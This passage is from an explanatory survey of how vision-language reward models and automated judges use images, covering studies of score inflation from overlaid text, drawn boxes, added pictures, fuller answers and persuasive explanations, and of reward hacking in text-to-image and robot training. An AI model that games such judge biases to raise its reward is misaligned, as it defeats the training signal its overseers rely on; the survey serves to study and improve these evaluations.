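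All of this assumes that annotators check the image. MM-RLHF annotators spent eight minutes per question, which suggests that they did, and it is hard to correct a segment in RLHF-V without looking. Neither fact shows that they checked every claim. The MM-RLHF guidelines refer annotators to a "true answer" as well as to the image, and comparing two texts is quicker than searching for a ball on a cluttered sofa. An inexpensive test would be to have a second group label the same pairs with the image hidden. In VLFeedback, people who could see the image agreed with one another on 76% of pairs. If people who could not see it agreed with them nearly as often, the image would have had little effect on the labels.

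## Whether features of an image can mislead a reward model

A reward model that uses the image can still be misled by it. A word printed on a cushion, a bright exposure or a box drawn around an object may raise an answer's score without improving the answer. The effect of such an error on training depends on who controls the image.

### When the user supplies the image

In ordinary chat the user uploads the photo and the policy writes only text, so the policy cannot brighten the picture to earn a better score. To see what a visual bias can still do, split the reward into a part that depends on the answer and a bonus $b$ that the image earns whatever the answer is:

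$$r(I,q,y) = s(I,q,y) + b(I)$$

Training compares answers to the same image and question, so the bonus cancels out. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which contains the same $b(I)$, and PPO's critic learns to predict it. Suppose a sharper copy of the dog photo raises the score of "A green sofa" from 2.0 to 2.5 and the score of the answer with the invented ball from 1.2 to 1.7. The gap is still 0.8, so the policy learns the same thing as it would from the original photo. The bonus matters only if a developer compares scores across images, for instance to pick the highest-scoring examples for more supervised training.

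A bias does harm here when it favours one answer over another. Suppose a cushion on the sofa has the word "BALL" printed on it, and this raises only the second answer's score, by 1.0, so that it now beats the first by 2.2 to 2.0. A policy trained on many such photos would learn to mention balls when it detects the word. It would behave normally on other photos, so a test set without printed words would not reveal the problem.

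### When the model makes images of its own

Some chat models now crop, mark up, sketch or generate images while they work on an answer, which developers call thinking with images. Each sampled answer contains its own images, so the bonus differs between answers to the same question and no longer cancels. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one includes a copy of the photo with a neat box around the dog, and the box adds 0.3 to the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the RLHF formula, the trained policy would produce the version with the box about 20 times as often.

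How much a model can use image features to mislead a reward model depends on its tools. A model that crops can only choose which part of the user's photo to show, while one that generates images controls every pixel. The scorer also has to receive the images. How a sketch looks doesn't affect the score if a rule checks the final answer against a reference, or if the reward model gets only the final text.

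### Higher scores for altered images

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, measured how much superficial changes to an image affect a judge model's score. They generated 500 images with DALL-E 3, 100 in each of five domains, such as people and indoor scenes. Many images deliberately departed from the instruction, for example by showing four flamingos instead of three. People rated how well each image matched its instruction, and the average was 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight judge models from 2025 or earlier then scored the images from 0 to 5, before and after changes such as extra brightness, black borders, boxes around objects and overlaid text.

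The table gives results for indoor scenes, one of the two domains where the changes had the most effect.

| Judge | Original score | Brightness | Border | Boxes | Overlaid text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | +3.1% | +4.2% | +13.2% | +6.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.38 | +9.1% | +17.1% | +0.4% | +10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | +13.7% | +13.7% | +80.2% | +44.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.69 | +1.0% | −1.2% | +14.1% | +13.8% |
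| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | +1.9% | +1.0% | −0.7% | +7.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | +12.3% | +20.9% | +28.4% | +107.5% |

The percentages look large partly because the original scores are low. GPT-4o's 80% increase is 0.9 points on a five-point scale, and most of the other changes are less than a quarter of a point. Still, one kind of overlaid text raised the average score for all eight judges in all five domains, so deliberately altering an image can raise judges' scores.

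Hwang and colleagues also count how often a change raised the average score. It rose in 67.65% of the combinations of domain and change for GPT-4o (23 of 34), and in 64.71% for GPT-4o-mini (22 of 34), the most robust judge by this measure. These shares are weaker evidence than they seem, because about half the averages would rise by chance even if the changes had no effect. For most changes, the team also tried several settings and reported the one that inflated the score most, which raises the share further. The boxes are a cleaner test because a researcher drew them by hand, without such a search. They had a large effect on GPT-4o and almost none on GPT-4.1-mini.

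A higher score is not necessarily less accurate. GPT-4o gave indoor scenes an average of 1.14 on the original images, while people gave them 2.48 on a slightly different scale. With boxes added, GPT-4o's average rose to 2.05. The boxes may have partly corrected a misperception by helping GPT-4o detect objects that were really there. This explanation is less plausible for brightness and borders. Hwang and colleagues did not report how well the judges' scores agreed with the human scores before or after the changes, so their experiment cannot show whether the changes made the scores more accurate.

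The team told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes that didn't affect the match between image and instruction, but this did little. The score inflation from borders fell from 10.4% to 10.1%, and the inflation from brightness rose from 5.9% to 6.2%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first reduced the effect of borders to 7.4%, but boxes, which had lowered scores by 1.0% under the ordinary prompt, now raised them by 4.1%. Having the judge compare two images instead of scoring one didn't prevent the problem either. In four of the five domains, overlaid text made a losing or tied set of images win.

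Hwang and colleagues tested judges that score a generated image against an instruction. In chat, the judge scores text about an image that both answers share, so most of these changes would shift both scores equally and not affect which answer is preferred. Overlaid text is the most likely exception, because it can agree with one answer and not the other, but they did not test that. The experiment applies more directly to models that add images to their own answers.

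### A bias towards answers with pictures in them

The evidence closest to chat comes from *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), a test of judges that includes 1,000 pairs of answers to visual reasoning problems. Some answers are pure text, while others include images that the model made along the way, for example by running code to mark up the picture. In 297 pairs, only one answer has images.

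On these mixed pairs, GPT-5 agreed with the label 88.2% of the time when the better answer contained images, but only 38.9% of the time when the better answer was text alone, a gap of 49.3 points. The gap was 36.0 points for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 27.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller reported gap of 17.9 points, although the detailed results imply about 16. These four were among the strongest judges in the test. In those detailed results, GPT-4.1 had a gap of about 73 points, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B had almost none, with agreement below 50% in both directions.

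GPT-5 usually chose the worse answer when that answer had pictures, so its accuracy on those pairs was well below 50%. Difficulty alone would push accuracy towards 50%, not below it. When both answers had the same format, GPT-5 was right about 73% of the time, so it could often tell good reasoning from bad.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough idea of the size of the bias. Suppose GPT-5 adds $a$ to the score of the better answer and $c$ to any answer with images. Then

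$$\sigma(a + c) = 0.882, \qquad \sigma(a - c) = 0.389,$$

which gives $a \approx 0.78$ and $c \approx 1.23$. By this estimate, having images was worth more to an answer than being right. The formula also predicts 69% accuracy on pairs with the same format, not far from the actual 73%. It treats all pairs as equally hard, which they are not, but a single fixed bonus for images accounts for most of the pattern.

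Human taste is an unlikely explanation. In 200 of the 297 mixed pairs, the rejected answer gave the wrong solution to a problem whose correct solution is known. In the other 97, three annotators independently found major errors in the rejected answer's reasoning. The benchmark also presents each pair in both orders, which rules out the order of the answers as an explanation.

The answers with images also differed from the text-only answers in other ways, though. They came from agents, models that can call tools over several turns, built on strong models such as o3 and GPT-5. The text-only answers came from a wider range of models, including GPT-4o. A judge might therefore be favouring the agents' style, or longer and more elaborate working. GPT-5 might also recognise and favour its own prose, but that cannot be the main cause, because Gemma 3 27B wrote none of the answers and still had a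 gap of about 70 points.

Another possibility is that the judges responded to what the images showed. A sketch with a mistaken line can make a mistaken argument look well supported, and a judge misled by it would be misreading evidence rather than giving credit for any picture at all. Removing the images from the answers, or replacing them with irrelevant ones, and rerunning the judges would help to separate these explanations. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues report no such test. The distinction may not matter much for a policy in training, since adding an image would raise the reward either way.

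### Training a model that controls the pixels

An image generator's whole output is a picture, so training can push it towards image features that mislead the reward model. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open model that can read and generate images, to produce images from text prompts. They used one reward at a time. One was the Human Preference Score (HPS), a reward model trained on people's choices between images. Another came from an object detector, and a third from a vision-language model that checks whether the image matches the prompt.

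Training on HPS led to vivid, over-saturated colours, while the detector and the matching model led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. The scores used as rewards rose, but scores for other qualities often fell. Under every reward, the images also contained malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

The rewards did little to discourage these defects. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one as free of defects and the other as flawed. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs because it still recognizes a bent racket as a racket, so a model trained on such a score gets no extra reward for straightening it.

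The evidence mostly suggests that training failed to fix the malformed objects rather than causing them. The team's own defect detector showed no meaningful improvement during training, which is compatible with defects that were there from the start. The case for reward hacking is stronger for the larger, 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro trained with HPS as the reward. On a separate benchmark, GPT-4o's ratings of its images rose from 0.55 to 0.65 for aesthetics but fell from 0.55 to 0.47 for realism. All the ratings rose for the weaker, 1-billion-parameter version, so by this measure it improved overall despite the imperfect reward. Superficial changes can also sway GPT-4o's ratings, so both results are less reliable than human ratings would be.

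Adding a second reward helped. The team used about 200 example images to refine a prompt asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to look for defects. With this prompt, Qwen gave the clean image the higher score in 161 of the 202 pairs. When the team combined this reward with HPS, the larger model's realism rating rose to 0.66, above its starting value, and its aesthetics rating fell back to 0.58. Combining HPS with the object detector instead gave better ratings overall, but realism reached only 0.57 and the saturated colours remained.

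Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, studied how facial attractiveness affects human rankings and reward model scores. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four face images and told them that all the images were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, people ranked the faces they found more attractive higher, including when the instructions asked only about image quality. The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and scored the results with five reward models trained on human preferences. In four of the five, attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score. Two models not trained on preferences did not show this pattern.

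Finally, they optimised images against one of these reward models, a version of HPS, with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". For the generator PixArt-α, a classifier's average attractiveness score for the images rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward rose too, although the images now contradicted the prompt. The reward model had accurately learned the bias in its labels. The general-purpose judges that Hwang and colleagues tested did not consistently give higher scores to images with beauty filters. GPT-4o's average score for images of people fell by 8.3% when a filter was applied. A bias found in one kind of scorer may therefore be absent from another.

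A policy can also mislead a reward model by changing the scene instead of the pixels. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model rewards a simulated robot when its task looks complete. In a nut assembly task, the model often gave the reward too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

### Chat models that crop and draw

None of the studies described here shows a chat model learning to put misleading features into its own images because a judge rewards them, though several come close.

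The problems reported so far with cropping come from rewarding the model for using the tool. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) describes a model that earned bonuses for using image tools and developed reward hacking during training. *CodeV* (2025) uses a judge to score each crop by whether it clearly shows the object the question asks about. It keeps this reward smaller than the one for a correct answer, and nearly switches it off for questions that need no visual search, because the reward could otherwise encourage pointless crops. A model can exploit such rewards by cropping too much or too loosely, even if the judge reads every crop correctly.

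Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process*, went further and rewarded the images a model generates while it answers. They trained BAGEL, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on visual search, jigsaw and spatial problems. The model could generate up to three images per answer, such as a copy of the photo with a red box around a licence plate. GPT-5.2 compared each generated image with the original and scored it from 1 to 10 on four points, including faithfulness and usefulness. A rule checked the final answer. This set-up has all the conditions needed for image features to mislead the reward model, and the team used no KL penalty.

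Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 62.0% after supervised training, 62.7% after reinforcement learning without scores from the judge, GPT-5.2, and 65.2% after reinforcement learning with them. On balance, the judge's scores helped the model answer correctly, at least over a short run of 120 training steps. The reward for correct answers probably limited how common useless but high-scoring images became.

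The gain does not rule out some reward hacking. GPT-5.2's scores could have risen faster than the real quality of the images, and checking this would require independent ratings of images from different points in training, which the study does not include. As in GRPO, the team subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which could also magnify a small bias. If four images score 8, 8, 8 and 9 on one of the criteria, the last gets a value of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 9 would give the same values. An extra point from the judge for a bolder red box could therefore push the model as hard as a real difference in quality.

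One published answer also contains an error that these rewards don't check. The model has to identify the number on a police van, and the correct option is "OU68 EPD". It generates an image with the right plate highlighted, misreads the plate in its text as "OU688EPO", and then chooses the correct option. GPT-5.2 scores the image and the rule scores the choice, so neither penalizes the misreading.

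## How well automated judges use the image

Many developers prompt a general vision-language model to judge answers instead of training a reward model. The judge receives the image, the question and some written criteria. In pointwise judging, it reads one answer and grades it, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers and picks the better one.

Pointwise grades suit GRPO, which needs a number for every sampled answer, while DPO needs pairs of answers. A pointwise grade depends on how strict the judge is, and two answers often tie. Strictness does not affect a pairwise choice, but a bias towards fuller answers can decide it. In both cases the judge reads a description of the picture along with the picture, so it can reward a description for sounding plausible.

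### What the image adds to a judge's accuracy

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, ran six judges on pairs of answers with and without the image. They define the Image Reliance Score (IRS) as the difference in accuracy, where accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer that people preferred:

$$\text{IRS} = \text{accuracy with the image} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

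The two benchmarks used were MLLM-as-a-Judge, with 7,756 pairs, and VL-RewardBench, with 1,247 pairs on questions that several smaller models got wrong. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) points out that the benchmarks' creators had not compared multimodal judges with a text-only one.

| Benchmark and condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | LLaVA-1.6-34B |
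| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | 66.45 | 66.92 | 65.28 | 58.95 |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | 65.46 | 64.94 | 62.46 | 59.96 |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge, IRS | 0.99 | 1.98 | 2.82 | −1.01 |
| VL-RewardBench, with image | 61.12 | 56.25 | 59.46 | 48.83 |
| VL-RewardBench, without image | 57.92 | 53.71 | 55.44 | 46.31 |
| VL-RewardBench, IRS | 3.20 | 2.54 | 4.02 | 2.52 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that judges make almost no use of images. Alternatively, the image may have little to add because the wording gives away most of the labels, as it does in several preference datasets. But GPT-4o was still wrong on a third of the pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge when it had the image, which left plenty of room for improvement. Wrong labels could account for some of that third. Zou and colleagues found many and corrected them by hand before testing, but this means they edited the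 labels used to test their own hypothesis.

The IRS is also a net figure. If the image corrects 11% of a judge's choices and spoils 10%, the IRS is one point, even though 21% of the choices changed. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) found a similar case in *It's Not What the Image Shows*. They gave 13 judges 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kicked the bucket" and asked how literally each phrase should be read. They paired some sentences with a picture of the right or wrong reading and told the judges to ignore it. Adding a picture changed about 20% of the labels, yet agreement with human annotators stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% whether the judges saw the right picture, the wrong one or none.

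Some of that 20% is ordinary sensitivity to the prompt, since deleting the instruction to ignore the picture changed 11.6% of the labels alone. When the two pictures produced different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of what the picture showed. An IRS near zero therefore means that the image did little to improve the judge's accuracy on those pairs, but the judge may still have reacted to it.

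### A preference for the fuller answer

Zou and colleagues attribute the low scores to informativeness bias, a tendency to favour the fuller answer even when the image contradicts it. To measure this bias, they had GPT-4o read each pair without the image and decide which answer went further beyond a minimal reply. In samples of 100 pairs from each benchmark, people agreed with its decision 91% and 94% of the time. The bias is the difference between two accuracies:

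$$\text{IB} = \text{accuracy where people preferred the fuller answer} - \text{accuracy where they preferred the other}$$

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the pairs where people preferred the fuller answer and on 26.3% of the others, a bias of 59.0 points. The overall accuracy hides this because people preferred the less full answer in only 32% of pairs:

$$0.68 \times 85.3 + 0.32 \times 26.3 \approx 66.4$$

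If the two kinds of pair were evenly mixed, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 56%, not far above guessing. Always picking the fuller answer would score 68% on the original mix, more than any of the study's eight judges scored with an ordinary prompt. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.6%.

GPT-4o picked the fuller answer in 85% of the pairs where people also preferred it and in 74% of the pairs where people preferred the other answer, so the merits of the answers made a difference of only about 12 percentage points. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough comparison of the two effects, as it did for judges that favour answers with pictures in them. By this estimate, being fuller added about 1.4 to an answer's log-odds of being picked, and being preferred by people added about 0.4.

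These figures depend on the assumption that people chose the less thorough answer because it was more accurate, but some may have found it more to the point. An accuracy of 26% is far below chance, so difficulty can't explain it.

Length explains part of the effect. When GPT-4o padded the shorter answers with repetition until both were within five words of each other, its bias as a judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 40.6 to 33.7. But repetition makes an answer worse to read, so some of the remaining bias could be a reasonable penalty for it.

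The bias was stronger without the image, by up to 18.6 points, so the image has some effect. If removing the image raised GPT-4o's bias by 10 points, then to match the overall IRS of 0.99, the image would have to raise accuracy by about 8 points on pairs where the fuller answer is worse and lower it by about 2 points on pairs where the fuller answer is better. This effect would barely show in an average over a benchmark with mostly easy pairs.

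### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues propose BIRCH, a procedure in which the judge corrects the candidate answers before choosing between them. It first changes whatever the image contradicts or doesn't support. In one example, it replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model cannot be confirmed. It then merges the corrected answers into a single text, called the anchor, and compares the original answers with it.

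A good anchor for the photo of the dog on the sofa would state that the dog is lying on a green sofa and that no ball is visible. The answer with the invented red ball then contradicts this text as well as the photo.

A simpler method is for the judge to answer the question itself and use that answer as the reference, but this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 65.1%. It helped where the fuller answer was worse, but elsewhere the judge rejected true details, such as the position of a street sign, because the reference didn't include them. When the reference was an image caption, the judge accepted an invented park name because the caption didn't show whether the name was visible. BIRCH avoids both problems by covering every detail in either answer.

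It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge to 75.8%, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B's from 65.3% to 75.1%, and the weaker LLaVA-1.6-34B's from 59.0% to 61.5%. The gains on VL-RewardBench were smaller, at 5.8 points for GPT-4o. Judging took about twice as long.

With BIRCH, GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.8 points. In the Bradley-Terry estimate, the advantage of being the more informative answer fell only from about 1.4 to 1.2, while the advantage of being the answer people preferred rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. BIRCH seems to have made the judge much better at telling which answer was right, but only slightly reduced its preference for more informative answers. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was right on only 45.3% of the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer.

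The anchor is also only as accurate as the judge that writes it. In one failure, the judge copied a candidate's "5.2 million" into the anchor when the correct figure was 5,200 million. A judge that mistakes a fold in the cushion for a ball will write the ball into the anchor, and the procedure will then favour the wrong answer.

### Failing to perceive and failing to use

One of Zou and colleagues' examples is a question about the name of a park. One answer is that the photo doesn't show the name, while the other is an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge picked the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the name could not be determined.

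Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted how often a judge fails to score a correct answer above one with a visual error, which they call perceptual judgment bias. They took correct answers, altered a visual detail in each, and had the judge compare the two versions. They also asked the judge a direct question about the image. When the judge misjudged the pair, they counted a failure to perceive if it also got the question wrong, and a failure to use what it had perceived if it got the question right.

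| Judge | Failed to perceive | Perceived but did not use | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

More than half of each judge's errors were failures to use the image. This share is probably somewhat too high, because a direct question can prompt a judge to notice the detail, and a judge can answer correctly by guessing.

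The last row shows the team's own judge, a version of Flex-Judge-VL-7B trained further on altered answers. A model wrote two altered versions of each correct answer. Both gave a wrong colour, number or position, but the first kept the same fluent reasoning, while the second had damaged reasoning as well. For example, if the correct answer explains that the dog is on a green sofa and so probably indoors, the first version might say the sofa is blue and still conclude that the dog is indoors. The second might also say the sofa is blue, but conclude that the dog must be at sea.

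The judge had to rank all three answers, with the correct one first and the doubly damaged one last. It earned 1 for the right order, 2/3 for swapping two neighbours, 1/3 for moving the correct answer to last place or the worst to first, and 0 for the reverse order. Training the judge on this reward with GRPO reduced the error rate from 23.5% to 14.3% using only about 3,000 examples.

A weakness of this reward is that a judge can earn much of it from the text alone. A judge could detect the answer with damaged reasoning without seeing the image. If it always ranked that answer last and guessed the order of the other two, it would earn 0.83 on average, compared with 0.5 for random ordering. GRPO still favours rankings that order the other two correctly, because it compares rankings of the same three answers. But the altered answer may contain traces of editing, as POVID's altered answers did.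 The test pairs also contain answers altered in this way, so some of the drop in errors may come from recognising edits. Testing the trained judge without the images would show how much.

Training on the altered answers improved the judge's agreement with people only slightly more than training on ordinary preference data. With 10,000 examples of either kind and the same pairwise reward, the judge's correlation with human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.454 on the ordinary data and to 0.458 on the altered answers. The three-way ranking reward raised it further, to 0.476, so the special data mattered less for general agreement than further training and the form of the reward. The altered answers were meant to reduce perceptual errors, but the comparison doesn't include the rate of those errors after training on ordinary data.

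### Replacing the image with a black one

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) disturbed each part of the judge's input in turn, whereas the studies so far changed the answers or removed the image. They tested 26 models as pointwise judges on 1,804 samples from 29 benchmarks, running several models both with and without extended thinking. Twelve people checked that the questions required the image, so text-only solutions are less of a concern here than in the older benchmarks.

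Five of the nine tests remove or replace something the judge needs, so its grade should fall. If $y$ is the original grade from 1 to 10 and $\hat y$ the new one, Bias-Deviation (BD) measures the fall as a share of the largest fall possible:

$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat y,\,0)}{y-1}\;\middle|\; y>1\right]$$

The other four tests make changes that should not matter. Bias-Conformity (BC) measures how stable the grade is:

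$$\text{BC} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{|y-\hat y|}{\max(y-1,\,10-y)}\right]$$

A judge that lowers its grade from 9 to 3 when the image is removed gets a BD of 6/8, or 0.75. A judge that lowers its grade from 9 to 7 after a harmless change gets a BC of 1 − 2/8, also 0.75. Higher is better on both measures.

| Change to the input | Measure | Average | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | GPT-5.1 |
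| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black image | BD | 0.287 | 0.912 | 0.680 | 0.192 |
| Empty question | BD | 0.317 | 0.278 | 0.589 | 0.211 |
| Black image and empty question | BD | 0.547 | 0.988 | 0.917 | 0.200 |
| Unrelated question | BD | 0.976 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Unrelated image | BD | 0.516 | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.296 |
| Detailed caption added to the question | BC | 0.856 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.911 |
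| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | BC | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.961 |
| Image rotated, flipped, recoloured and so on | BC | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.867 |
| Text written onto the image | BC | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.903 | 0.908 |

BD scores on the black image vary widely, even among models of similar general ability. GPT-4.1 mini has the lowest, 0.049, which may be only noise, because BD counts drops in a judge's grade and ignores rises. A judge that ignores the image would still have a BD of 0.07 if its grade for an answer moved at random from 8 to 7 or 9.

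A low BD on this test could also reflect the judge's instructions. The judge has to grade how well the answer follows the question in the context of the image, but has no rule for missing evidence. One judge might treat a black image as a failed upload and grade the rest of the answer, while another might give the lowest grade because it can't verify anything. A third might give every such answer 5 out of 10 to mean "can't tell", which would produce a BD of 0.5 for an answer that originally earned 9. All three could be using the image equally well when they have one.

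Lee and colleagues reran three judges with the option to reply "N/A". GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B used it on nearly half of the samples with a missing image, a missing question or both. Excluding the samples answered "N/A" lowered average BD on these tests from 0.223 to 0.153 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.377 to 0.176 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Lee and colleagues take the small changes in overall scores as support for their protocol.

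I would instead count abstentions as successes, because a judge should decline to grade an answer without the evidence. Both judges would then score nearly 0.6 on these tests, much better than their original results. This change helps less with the black image alone, because the judges abstained more often when the question was missing. It also does little for the third judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, which abstained on only 6.5% of all samples.

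Swapping the image for an unrelated one gives better evidence, because the judge still has an image to check the answer against. GPT-5.1 scored only 0.296 on this test, compared with 1.000 when the question was swapped instead. The averages over all models were 0.516 for swapped images and 0.976 for swapped questions. The judges almost always penalise an answer that doesn't match the question, but often fail to penalise one that doesn't match the image. In one case, a picture of elephants replaced the image of a financial report. The judge noted that the picture was unrelated but still gave the answer a high grade because its arithmetic was consistent.

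Telling the judge to check every input raised the overall score from 0.612 to 0.644 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.660 to 0.694 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but lowered it from 0.647 to 0.600 for LLaVA-Critic-7B. A longer prompt that walks the judge through each input helped all three, but the gains came with less stability under harmless changes.

### Stability under harmless changes

Judges look much better on the tests with harmless changes. When text is added to the image, the average BC is 0.874, which means a grade of 9 moves by about one point. This is a mild test because the text is only the question or a keyword from it, in a box on extra canvas below the picture. The test doesn't show what happens when the text agrees with a wrong answer.

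Some of the visual changes can also make a correct answer wrong. Every sample combines seven to nine adjustments, such as contrast and film grain, with a geometric change that may turn the image upside down or mirror it. If an answer says the dog is on the left of the sofa, mirroring the photo makes that answer false, and a careful judge should lower its grade. Some of the shortfall from 1 therefore comes from judges grading correctly.

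A high BC may also mean that a judge gives nearly everything the same grade. LLaVA-Critic-72B had the best scores on the visual changes and the inserted text, at 0.931 and 0.942, but scored only 0.147 with a black image. Its grades varied much less from sample to sample than those of most other judges.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, found a more extreme case in a newer model. Their judges decide whether an agent in a simple grid world completed its task, and each successful run is paired with one in which a small change to the world makes the same actions fail. GPT-5.4 always gave the same verdict whether it received the frames as one combined image or separately, but mainly because it nearly always answered "failed". It accepted only 6% of the successful runs. Gemini 3 Flash distinguished the two runs in 67% of pairs. The percentages suggest that there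 were only about 18 pairs, and grid worlds are very different from chat, but in both settings a judge can score high on consistency without being able to tell success from failure.

### Newer judges and persuasive explanations

Most of the judges above date from 2025 or earlier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. The judges accepted or rejected a single answer about an image, and the answer stayed the same whether or not it came with a supporting explanation.

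When wrong answers came without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of them on average. They rejected 29.7% when the answers came with a plain justification and 28.6% when they came with step-by-step reasoning. Arguments written to be persuasive were no better than these ordinary explanations at getting wrong answers accepted. With a plain justification, the judges also wrongly rejected fewer correct answers (12.6%, down from 23.3%), so overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

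Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong, $d'$, from its reluctance to accept, $c$. With $z$ for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve,

$$d' = z(\text{wrong rejected}) - z(\text{correct rejected}), \qquad c = \tfrac12\big[z(\text{wrong rejected}) + z(\text{correct rejected})\big].$$

These formulas, applied to the average rates, give a $d'$ of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with plain ones, so the judges' ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones hardly changes. The value of $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84, which means the judges became more willing to accept any answer. This shift would mostly cancel out in a comparison if every answer came with an equally convincing explanation. It matters when a wrong answer has a good explanation and a right one has none, which is close to the situation where informativeness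 bias does harm.

Explanations affected the newest judges less, but not consistently. GPT-5.4's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 35.4% when they had no explanation to 27.1% when they had a plain one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%, although Luna did accept more wrong answers on a separate set of questions about locating objects. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the wrong answers in the main test, so other OpenAI models may have accepted some because they make the same mistakes.

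Weak perception can't fully explain why persuasive explanations mislead the judges. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly themselves, yet persuasive explanations lowered their rate of rejecting wrong answers from 84% to 77%. When Cai and colleagues replaced the image with a blank one for 11 judges, sensitivity ($d'$) fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type, so the judges were still using the image.

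### When a low score is a false alarm

A blank image tests whether a judge reacts to a missing picture, which may reveal little about how it uses a picture's content. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found that four proprietary judges changed their verdict on 77% of samples when the image was replaced with a blank one, but on 57% when it was replaced with an unrelated one. Four open models changed theirs less often with a blank image (24%) than with an unrelated one (41%).

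Khanbayov and Kurban examine a more precise test, which keeps the text fixed and edits the image to make a false claim true. For example, if an answer wrongly says the sofa is blue, the edit turns the sofa blue, and the judge's verdict should improve. Their Verdict Grounding Score is the share of verdicts that change after such an edit minus the share that change when the image is only re-encoded, so a judge that ignores the image scores zero.

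A judge can get a grounding score of zero because it ignores the image, or because it reads the original photo correctly but misses the edit. To distinguish these cases, Khanbayov and Kurban add a detection test on the unedited photo, where the judge should score a correct answer above a copy of that answer with one visual error. Guessing gives at most 50%. On a small set of 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision passed the detection test every time but had a grounding score of zero. An auditor with only the grounding score would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored the pictures.

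Averaged over four datasets, the results for some of the nine judges were as follows.

| Judge | Verdict Grounding Score | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B, trained to score reasoning steps | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.01 | 0.48 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, had the highest average on both tests, which suggests that judges are improving. The detection rates are hard to interpret because the errors are artificial, and the low grounding scores are harder still. Open judges reached detection rates of up to 64% on some datasets without seeing the image, so a rate slightly above 50% is weak evidence that a judge uses the image.

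Neither measure predicted how well a judge would choose among several answers, a task closer to how judges are used in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored low on both measures, but on questions about charts it picked a visually wrong answer 11% of the time, the lowest rate among the eight judges compared. The rate was 42% for VisualPRM-8B and 71% for Llama-3.2-Vision.

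## What happens to answers when an imperfect reward is optimised

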